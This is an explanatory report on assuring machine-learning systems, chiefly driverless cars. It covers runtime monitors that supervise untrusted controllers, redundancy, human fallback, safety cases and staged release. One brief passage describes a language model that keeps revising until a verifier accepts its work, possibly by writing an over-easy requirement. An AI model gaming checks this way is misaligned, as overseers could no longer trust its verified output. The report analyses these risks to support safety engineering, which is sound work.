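Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for a car, because at ten images a second it means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 per cent of those, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes. Engineers must also decide what the car should do after an alarm, which is a question of architecture.

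The National Academies note that novelty detection works only if the network's features distinguish new objects from known ones. A network trained to tell vehicles from pedestrians may have learned nothing that separates a closed lane from an open one, so the two can have almost identical features. Engineers can test for this by leaving all road works out of the training data and counting how many the detector flags. The result applies to objects that are new to the network but already known to engineers.

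The committee also asks whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object the training data lack. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, can be used to estimate a related quantity, the probability that the next object is of a new kind. If N₁ kinds of object appear exactly once among n recorded objects, this probability is about N₁/n. For example, if 30 kinds appear exactly once among 30,000 objects, the probability is about one in 1,000. This estimate also assumes that the surroundings stay the same.

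### Testing the model and testing the car

Researchers usually apply these methods to a model on its own. The National Academies call this learner-centric evaluation and contrast it with application-centric evaluation, which assesses the integrated system in its surroundings.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes its vehicles' entries into construction zones to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Tests with altered images could have exposed a recognition failure but not the wrong priorities, because the perception network might have reported every cone correctly.

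NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a clearer example from an earlier recall. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down, but still not stop. Even a detector that passes every test doesn't make the car safe if the rest of the car responds badly.

A system test for road works would send the whole car towards a closure, on a test track or in a simulator running all its software, and check that the car stays out. The DMV needs this kind of evidence because it wants the cars to respond to hazards as well as detect them. System tests are slower than model tests, and a failure may not reveal which part was at fault. Engineers therefore have reason to run many model tests first, then build system tests around the worst weaknesses they find. They also have to consider the fleet as a whole. Seven cars drove between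 cones on the same day in May, as one would expect if cars with the same software share a weakness.

Tyler Cody and Peter Beling, writing in INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026), describe how the scope of testing is steadily widening. In 2020 engineers had to test a model as one function inside a system, taking account of its data and uncertain performance. By 2025 they also had to consider operators, organisations and changes over the system's life, so testing had to continue during use. Cody and Beling expect that by 2030 many systems will be "AI-generated", meaning that AI produces or changes the requirements, code and tests. Engineers would then have to evaluate the process that generates these as well as the finished system. Among other things, Cody and Beling worry that AI-written tests might repeat normal conditions instead of exploring the full range of conditions in which the system has to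 work.

Their forecast relies heavily on SERC's own workshops and reports no experiments. But AI already produces some of the tools for this work. Vibecheck, which came second in the verification contest, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. It received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track. The organisers can check its counterexamples by running the network on them, but they have no such check for its proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce proofs that other software can check.

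## Can system architecture make an untrusted AI component safe to use?

Even after extensive testing, a large neural network may fail in ways its makers did not foresee. Runtime assurance lets an untrusted controller run a machine, but only while a simpler mechanism can still prevent an accident. In a well-known example that involves no AI, a student F-16 pilot passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

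*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a general pattern. The untrusted controller here was a pilot, but it could equally be a neural network.

### The pattern and the time it needs

In a driverless car, the pattern has four parts. A high-performing learned component, the primary controller, proposes a command such as "accelerate". A runtime monitor uses a simple model of the car's motion to check whether the car could still stop in time after carrying out the command. A switching rule lets the command through if it could, and otherwise gives control to a fallback, which brakes.

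The monitor has to act before the car breaks any safety rule. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if the system can go on obeying the rule from there. For a car that is approaching an obstacle at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*, the distance *d* to the obstacle must satisfy

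*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop if the brakes work instantly. But suppose the monitor's checking interval, its computing time and the build-up of brake pressure add up to half a second, and the faulty primary controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared throughout. The car then covers almost 8 metres and reaches 16.5 metres per second before it starts to brake, and it needs about 23 more metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to intervene when the obstacle is still 31 metres away. Engineers also have to prove that the delay can never exceed half a second.

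| Part | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Primary controller | It rarely needs the fallback and cannot disable the other parts |
| Monitor | Its information is accurate enough, and it reacts while the fallback can still work |
| Switch | It acts within the assumed time, even if the primary controller has frozen |
| Fallback | It keeps the car safe from every state in which it may take over |

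The fallback must also bring the system to a safe state. An aircraft can circle and a car can usually stop, though stopping on a level crossing is not safe. For a simple machine, engineers can calculate all the safe states in advance. For a complicated one, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

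The pattern is attractive mainly because its safety proof does not depend on how the primary controller works. Developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, which avoids much of the difficulty of reusing old test evidence. The network's quality still matters, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not entirely replace the need for confidence in the primary controller. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 activations and a retrained network needs it ten times as often, there will be ten times as many accidents.

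Unnecessary interventions are also dangerous. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot thought a single false activation would make pilots do so. To set the timing, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an activation would not annoy pilots if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up.

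### Results in the air and on the road

A more recent system, Guardrails, adjusts the pilot's commands gradually instead of switching abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe its tests on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The aircraft receives a mixture of two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

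The weight λ is e^(−β*h*), where *h* is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the system reacts. λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the fallback has control.

Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, but the g-force sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had kept its commands within the limit, which was enough to keep the g-force within it in the simplified model behind the safety argument, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way and overshot. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

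These flights are good evidence for runtime assurance, but weaker evidence for its use with AI. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, and Guardrails supervised a human pilot. A neural network might reach the limits more often, or change its commands faster than a human pilot can. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test with a neural network as the primary controller. Even in that test, human pilots would take over if anything happened outside the foreseeable conditions.

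Automatic emergency braking is the nearest equivalent on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems gave some protection against hitting the vehicle ahead, but none against side-on crashes at intersections. In the 2016 Tesla crash, a truck crossed the car's path, so this weakness has been known for a decade.

### When the monitor needs AI too

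The most serious objection to runtime assurance for a driverless car is that the monitor may need its own neural network to find pedestrians, and could then fail in the same way as the component it checks. An aircraft's instruments, by contrast, can measure its altitude without AI.

When engineers already know the right answers, they can find a neural network's errors before deployment, as work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system shows. The system's designers had calculated the best advice to the pilot for a huge number of encounters between two aircraft, but the resulting table was too big for the computers on board. A neural network can store the table in far less space, but with some errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks on every entry in simplified versions of the table and saved the entries that the networks got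 wrong. In use, the software checks these saved entries before it consults the network.

In the best designs, the network gave the right advice for at least 97 per cent of the table's entries, and the list corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the network and list together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table. Their combined output matches the table at every point in it, however bad the network is, because a worse network only needs a longer list. The guarantee does not cover situations between those points, and the full aviation tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. The method also needs a table of right answers, which nobody has for street images.

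Many proposed monitors for self-driving cars check only whether the planned manoeuvre is safe, assuming that the primary system has correctly detected what is on the street. If the primary system misses a pedestrian, the monitor can approve a manoeuvre that hits her.

Adding sensors doesn't solve the problem if the software combines their data badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But its software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" or "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path.

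Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the monitor its own perception system with a much simpler task. It would only detect that something is there and keep the car out of a generous box around it. Because it would not classify objects, it would have had no labels to switch between in Arizona. They think a simpler picture of the street should intuitively be more trustworthy, but admit that this is hard to prove. They offer three arguments for using such monitors anyway: diversity, narrow operating domains and defence in depth.

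### How much a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same person one time in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶).

Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as low sun. These shared misses occur on 10⁻⁴ of demands. The remaining misses coincide by chance on (0.9 × 10⁻³)², or about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, of demands. The total is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred times the rate calculated for independent detectors.

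Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a third detector that low sun also blinds would leave the combined miss rate at about 10⁻⁴. Reducing the shared portion of the misses from 10 to 1 per cent would help far more, lowering the rate to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Redundancy can also increase false alarms, which add up if either detector can trigger the brakes. Requiring both to agree avoids this, but then their misses add up, to about 2 in 1,000.

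Evidence suggests that groups of perception networks are more reliable than their individual members, but it does not show how often separately trained networks miss the same person. Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong reason to expect independence, because some scenes are hard for any detector. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, a situation that was probably in no one's test set. Researchers have also designed image patterns that disrupt many different classifiers, which shows that separate networks can share weaknesses under attack but not how often they do in ordinary traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby give no measured correlation for either case.

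Engineers can measure how far two detectors' failures overlap by collecting the demands (occasions when a person must be detected) that one misses and checking how many the other catches. If the second detector catches all of 30 such misses, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most a tenth of them. When the first detector misses one demand in 1,000, collecting 30 misses takes about 30,000 demands, and the result supports a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁴. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ would take 3,000 misses, or about three million demands, the same number needed to test the pair as a single black box. A second detector can therefore make a car much safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a given level of safety.

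A simulator can produce misses faster, but they may not be the misses that occur on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is feasible to justify modest confidence in independence, but not the confidence needed to multiply two small probabilities.

### Narrow domains and layers of defence

One argument is that a simple monitor may be good enough if it handles only one kind of driving. In slow traffic, it could combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could look further ahead with cameras and conventional image processing, and reduce the car's speed. Another mechanism would recognise the current situation, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "micro-ODD", and select the right monitor.

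Choosing a monitor to suit the driving situation should reduce false alarms and abrupt braking. But the mechanism that chooses must also be trustworthy, since a monitor designed for traffic jams may react too late on a highway. Bloomfield and Rushby think that recognising the situation is a fairly simple task that might not need AI, but they have not demonstrated this. A more drastic option is to change the service. For example, a driverless shuttle with its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians in traffic.

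Defence in depth is an arrangement taken from nuclear power. One system runs the plant, another intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds those limits. Engineers base their strongest safety claims on the shutdown system. The other two systems make shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, rare.

In the car, the primary AI would drive, a separate AI system would look for danger as the middle layer, and conventional emergency braking would be the last layer. Suppose the primary AI identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the middle layer, the emergency system might later detect an unknown obstacle and brake hard. The middle layer, which also treats the box as an unknown obstacle, could change lanes well before that. It doesn't have to be extremely reliable, because its purpose is to make emergency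 braking rare enough for passengers to accept.

This is the most convincing of the three arguments because it requires the least of the AI components. However, it covers only the hazards that the last layer can handle. Emergency braking cannot prevent every kind of crash, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted accidents between human drivers into 37 categories. Braking also doesn't keep robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews. To avoid hitting a child who is about to run out from between parked vans, the car still depends on learned perception or on driving slowly.

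Bloomfield and Rushby consider an AI-based monitor weakly assured at best if the system has no conventional last layer. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call for research on AI checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Demonstrating this is difficult because a checker that uses a neural network is as hard to test and inspect as any other neural network.

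### People as the fallback

A human driver can make sense of scenes that confuse a neural network, but only if they are paying attention. Bloomfield and Rushby write that people often either ignore an automated system or trust it completely. The driver in the 2016 Tesla crash relied too heavily on Autopilot.

Handover also takes time. Suppose a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres in that time. If it first detects a lane closure from 100 metres away, it will be inside the closure before the driver brakes. A person can therefore be the fallback only for problems that the car recognises early, or after it has slowed down or stopped by itself. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) requires designers to plan for cases where the system leaves its intended operating conditions and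 returning control to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

Even alert experts can make things worse. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. On the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, smoke would have suggested a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down. Several instruments showed that the fault was in the left engine. That engine later failed, and the plane crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. A driver who takes over from a neural network may also misunderstand what has gone wrong, and has less time to find out.

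In the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's magazine, Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber used a simulation to study how the division of work between people and AI affects safety. An unmanned vehicle must cross a minefield, and a person or an AI model judges whether each stretch of road is clear. They combined seven ways of sharing this task with three ways of choosing a detour, making 21 arrangements, and ran the simulation 5,000 times for each setting.

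They assumed that people judge more consistently than AI across different kinds of terrain but get tired, so with every decision the simulated person became slightly less accurate and more willing to accept the AI's answer. The table shows how change affected six of the seven ways of sharing the task.

| Who judges the road | Larger maps, with tiring people | Change of terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Risk worsens | Among the most stable |
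| AI alone | Stable | Mine hits vary widely |
| AI, with a person approving or redoing its work | Risk worsens | Among the least stable |
| AI, passing doubtful cases to a person | Less affected | Among the least stable |
| Person, passing doubtful cases to AI | Less affected | Among the most stable |
| Whichever is better on that terrain | Fairly stable | Highly variable |

The usual form of human oversight, in which the AI proposes and a person approves, did badly on both tests. The most stable arrangements were not always the fastest or safest, so the best choice depends on how well designers know the conditions in advance.

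These results follow from figures that Singh and Szajnfarber chose rather than measured. For example, they set the AI's accuracy at 55 to 75 per cent in woodland and 80 to 85 per cent on sand. Hitting a mine only caused a delay, and the AI's stated confidence always matched its accuracy, which is not true of real models. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the division of work matters than that any one arrangement is best. It supports their recommendation to test people and AI together under changed conditions.

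Singh and Szajnfarber also assumed that a person is always available. Waymo has fewer remote support staff than cars, which normally works because few cars need help at once. But in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled many of its cars, and they needed help at the same time. If 300 cars each need two minutes of help and ten people are on duty, the last car waits about an hour. This is another common-cause failure, because a single event both stops the cars and overloads their fallback.

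### Could AI-written proofs make monitors easier to verify?

Suppose a mathematical proof makes engineers 99.9 per cent confident that a monitor has no faults, and the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then roughly 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. This multiplication is easier to defend than multiplying the failure rates of two neural networks, because a faultless monitor works on hard demands as well as easy ones. Such proofs have traditionally required a lot of expert labour, which is one reason to keep monitors small.

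AI could reduce the labour of verifying monitors, and engineers would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it doesn't matter how an AI system produces a design if a trusted conventional tool can check the result. In one approach they describe, a language model translates a written requirement into a formal one, and a verification tool analyses it. If the tool finds a problem, the model receives the error report and tries again. With less work per proof, engineers could verify monitors that cover more hazards, or verify them again after each change. Bloomfield and Rushby do not measure how much labour this would save.

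A checked proof can still prove the wrong requirement. A language model that keeps revising until the verification tool accepts its work might write a requirement that is too easy for the monitor to satisfy, such as braking for people only when the car is already stationary. Someone who understands the hazard has to read the formal requirement and confirm that it means what the engineers intended.

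The proof also depends on the model of the machine. Guardrails overshot its g-force limit because the real aircraft did not respond as the simplified model predicted. A longer proof from the same model, or one that took less work to produce, would not have prevented that. In a driverless car, AI-written proofs could help show that the monitor brakes whenever it detects a person in the way, but not that it detects everyone who is there.

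## How is the evidence combined into a safety case and kept valid?

When the driverless car is nearly ready for release, its engineers have a hazard analysis, targets for the pedestrian detector, test records and proofs about the monitor. None of these alone shows that the car is safe enough to release, so the engineers have to combine them into one argument, the safety case.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

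A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as a test log. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim. Engineers usually draw these as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the tree. *Assurance 2.0* and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording of the detector missing a person. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as a mistake in how testers counted misses.

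Suppose the main claim is that missed detections cause the car to hit at most one person in ten million hours of driving. The engineers use the figures from earlier sections to divide this claim into four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People step into the car's path at most once every ten hours | Recordings from the streets where it will drive | The recordings date from the school holidays |
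| 2. The detector misses at most one of them in 10,000 | 30,000 demands without a miss, none used in training | Only 300 of the demands came at dusk |
| 3. The backup brake fails on at most 1 per cent of those misses | 300 track tests without a failure | The detector could see everyone in the tests |
| 4. The car drives only where and when these figures apply | Tests of its map, light and rain checks | New road works are not on the map |

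If all four claims are true, the main claim follows, because 0.1 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 is one in ten million. The engineers can answer some of the defeaters with more work, for example by recording the streets in term time.

Claim 3 is the unsupported step. It says the backup fails for at most 1 per cent of the people the detector misses, but the 300 tests without a failure support that limit only for people the detector could see. The engineers would need 300 real misses, which would take about three million demands to collect if the detector misses one person in 10,000. They could instead collect 30 misses and claim only that the backup fails on at most 10 per cent of them. The main claim would then weaken to one collision in a million hours, and somebody would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

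### AMLAS and a complete example

The University of York's process for learned components is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine it with reusable patterns for the argument. A Swedish team followed the whole process for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the complete safety case, which shows what each of the six stages involves:

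1. **Scoping.** The team described the system and its operational design domain, then assigned safety requirements to the learned component. They identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason.
2. **Requirements.** They turned these into measurable limits. For example, the component could miss pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7 per cent of images.
3. **Data.** They specified what would make the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and generated separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
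4. **Training.** They trained the network and checked it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on data that had played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment.** The team put the component into the braking system and tested the whole system.

Each stage after the first repeats as the design changes, and each ends with its own argument. The full process produces 34 documents, datasets and other items. SMIRK needed all of them even though its operating conditions were limited to a straight country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

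In SMIRK, radar finds an object in the car's path and a neural network decides whether it is a pedestrian. A novelty detector then rejects unfamiliar objects to prevent unnecessary braking. In the verification tests, the detector reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised the share of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. The component still passed because the limit was 7 per cent.

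The results for different groups are more worrying, because 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of a male road worker. The other pedestrians in the verification images were a woman in business clothes and a child. The training images had shown only people in casual or business clothes, so the novelty detector probably treated the road worker's clothes as unfamiliar. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, so one mistake can last for the vehicle's whole approach.

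Another requirement allowed only 1 per cent of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results table used a limit of 3 per cent. The measured figure with the novelty detector was 2.3 per cent, so the component failed the requirement as originally written, although the team concluded that it had met every requirement. Outsiders can find such problems because Borg and colleagues published the whole safety case.

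In the system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and prevented 23 collisions. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample of real situations that require braking, they would support only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 12 per cent of them.

A team other than AMLAS's inventors completed the process for SMIRK, but nobody built a second SMIRK without it, so the project does not show whether the process makes a system safer. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is only for components that learn from labelled examples before release, which excludes those that keep learning in use.

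### Assurance 2.0

AMLAS specifies what a team should produce. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) provides rules for judging the reasoning in a safety case for any kind of system.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This often requires an extra "side claim", such as claim 4 in the pedestrian example. Without it, the first three claims could be true of the city's streets while the car hit people somewhere else. Engineers who can't yet make a step deductive add a side claim with no evidence, as a reminder that something is missing.

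They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

[*P*(*e*|*c*) − *P*(*e*|not *c*)] ÷ [*P*(*e*|*c*) + *P*(*e*|not *c*)]

The resulting score is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a good detector misses one person in 100,000 and a bad one misses one in 5,000. The good detector has a 99 per cent chance of handling 1,000 demands without a miss, and the bad one has an 82 per cent chance, so a record of 1,000 demands without a miss scores only 0.09. Over 30,000 demands the chances are 74 and 0.25 per cent, and the score is 0.99. The comparison is also useful with rough judgements such as "low" or "high", which Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer to exact numbers.

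It can also expose careless wording. Almost any system will eventually pass 30,000 tests if nobody counts the failures in between. The claim should be that the system passed 30,000 consecutive tests, with no other failures.

A safety case is ready when the engineers have answered or consciously accepted every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The second condition is hard to check because engineers can't prove that they have found every doubt, just as they can't prove that they have listed every hazard.

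By 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had used these ideas in training for engineers and managers and in research projects with regulators and industry. They reported some success but no measurements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) later applied the framework to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and found that practitioners still have to choose their own thresholds for accepting evidence.

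### Structured safety cases for AI systems

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases depend too heavily on fixed specifications and stable designs. Developers often discover what a large AI model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update the model without telling the companies that use it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test the model's output against.

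Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the building blocks of a safety case into types. Claims can assert a property, set a constraint or describe a capability. They distinguish five types of argument and seven families of evidence, including experiments, expert judgement and data from use. The types may overlap. They combine these building blocks into templates for recurring problems, such as keeping a case valid when the model changes.

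One of these types, the comparative argument, is already used for driverless cars. Waymo claims that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Such an argument does not require a definition of perfect driving, but its strength depends on the quality of the benchmark.

Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. This is a real use, but a failure would be far less dangerous than in a car, where it could kill someone.

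| Approach | What it adds | How people have evaluated it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A process and list of evidence for a learned component | One complete independent application, in a simulator | Whether the chosen limits are strict enough |
| Assurance 2.0 | Rules for checking each step and seeking defeaters | Training courses and research projects | How much remaining doubt is acceptable |
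| Lee and colleagues | Types and templates for AI systems, including changing ones | A literature review and one case study | Whether the templates help people find mistakes |

The three approaches can be used together. A car maker could collect evidence about its detector with AMLAS, check the reasoning with Assurance 2.0 and plan for updates with a template from Lee and colleagues. None of these evaluations compares teams that used an approach with similar teams that did not.

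### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the engineers are 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims in the pedestrian example. If the claims are independent, their confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Whether or not the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the four 5 per cent doubts, or 20 per cent, so confidence in all four is at least 80 per cent. It cannot exceed 95 per cent, the confidence in any single claim.

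To be 95 per cent confident in the main claim, one would need almost 99 per cent confidence in each of the four supporting claims. Larger cases need even more confidence in each claim. With 20 independent claims at 95 per cent each, overall confidence falls to 36 per cent. Without assuming independence, the 20 doubts of 5 per cent could add up to 100 per cent, so no minimum confidence is guaranteed.

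These percentages measure confidence in a claim, not the risk of a crash, so a 20 per cent doubt about the collision limit does not mean a 20 per cent chance of a collision. The percentage also doesn't show how far the true rate might be above the limit, which could be slightly or a thousand times.

Another objection is that the inputs may be little more than opinions. An engineer could write "95 per cent" beside claim 3 even though its tests involved the wrong people. The calculation would treat that number the same as one based on 30,000 relevant demands.

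More elaborate methods of calculating confidence in a safety case also have problems. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and made every one produce implausible results by changing the proposers' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use only simple products and sums. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on their framework, also rejects the idea that a single measurement can express confidence.

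Practitioners share these concerns. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists, which they preferred to numerical methods. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts, so the sample may not represent the whole field.

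Numbers are still useful for finding weak points. If engineers lower their confidence in claim 3 from 95 to 50 per cent, the estimate for the whole case, which treats the claims as independent, falls from 81 to 43 per cent. Even if neither figure is exact, engineers can see from the drop that more daylight tests of the detector would be a poor use of their time.

### Confirmation bias and evidence of benefit

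The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, noticing evidence that the system is safe and overlooking evidence that it isn't.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed serious dangers that careful work would have revealed. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

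Outside reviewers can help, but they often arrive late, when changing the design is expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking another team to write a "countercase", an argument that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier task because it needs only one strong defeater. For the car, the team might begin with the mismatch between claim 3 and its tests.

Specialists disagree about whether answering a defeater should increase confidence in a safety case. Diemert and colleagues explain that some think it only restores the confidence there was before anyone raised the defeater, while others think that finding and resolving one should add confidence. On the second view, a score of "nine out of ten defeaters resolved" can seem reassuring, but authors could improve it by adding trivial defeaters they know how to answer.

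Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is weak. Regulations or standards require them in industries including rail, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas, and Bloomfield and Rushby say they have served traditional systems well. But nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of accident rates with and without them. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also changed the regulator and many working practices, so it is hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the safety cases.

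There is better reason to believe that written safety arguments help people find mistakes, as the published SMIRK safety case does. A fair experiment would give several teams the same evidence with hidden flaws, have only some of them write a structured safety case, and count the flaws each team found. This would be much cheaper than measuring accident rates, but it could show only that safety cases improve the analysis.

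### Assurance after release

The four claims in the pedestrian example can become false after the car goes on sale, so engineers can link each one to a safety performance indicator, a measurement that triggers action when it crosses a set limit. Lee and colleagues describe recent work that connects the claims in AI safety cases to live measurements in this way.

If 100 cars drive day and night, they drive a total of 2,400 hours a day, so claim 1 allows an average of 240 demands a day.

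| Claim | Indicator | Possible trigger for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rate of demands | Demands per week | More than 1,800, when the claim allows an average of 1,680 |
| 2. Detector | Misses per 10,000 demands (about 42 days) | Four or more, when the claim allows an average of one |
| 3. Backup brake | Failures after a miss | Any failure |
| 4. Operating conditions | Time spent outside them | Any unplanned departure |

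If claim 2 is true and misses are independent, the probability of four or more misses in 42 days is less than 2 per cent. The indicator would therefore rarely raise a false alarm, but it could take weeks to reveal a problem. The first indicator reacts sooner because demands are much more common than misses.

Monitoring cannot quickly fix the weakness in claim 3. At the permitted miss rate, the fleet would take more than 11 years to record 100 misses, and the backup should fail in only one of them. The car may also have no record of a miss if neither the detector nor the backup reacts and the person jumps clear.

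Drift monitoring checks for changes in the inputs before they cause accidents. For example, a sharp rise in the share of demands at dusk would be a reason to reassess claim 2 even if the car hasn't missed anyone yet. Engineers can also compare new images with the original dataset. Borg and colleagues used the range of colours in their dataset as the reference, which would reveal night scenes. But a person in unfamiliar clothes hardly changes the colours of a whole image, so drift monitoring can miss the kind of change that affected SMIRK's road worker.

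Engineers should also reassess the safety case, without waiting for an indicator, after events such as the retraining of a network, expansion to a new city, a serious near miss or a change in a supplier's software. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes in November 2026 were rebutting defeaters for any claim that its June update had solved the problem. When a claim fails, engineers have to trace which other claims depended on it and decide whether the cars can keep driving in the meantime.

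### Staged release: Utah's prescribing pilot

A developer can also limit harm by starting small and loosening oversight as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
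2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The system can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance, cannot prescribe oral medicines, and does not handle severe acne. These restrictions matter most in the later stages, when a patient may start using a treatment before anyone has checked it.

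The patient numbers support only modest claims. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no harmful errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate would be 3 per cent. After 500 prescriptions with no harmful errors, it would be 0.6 per cent. Weekly sampling is much less sensitive. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a week, two of them harmful, and a physician checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the harmful ones is only about 10 per cent.

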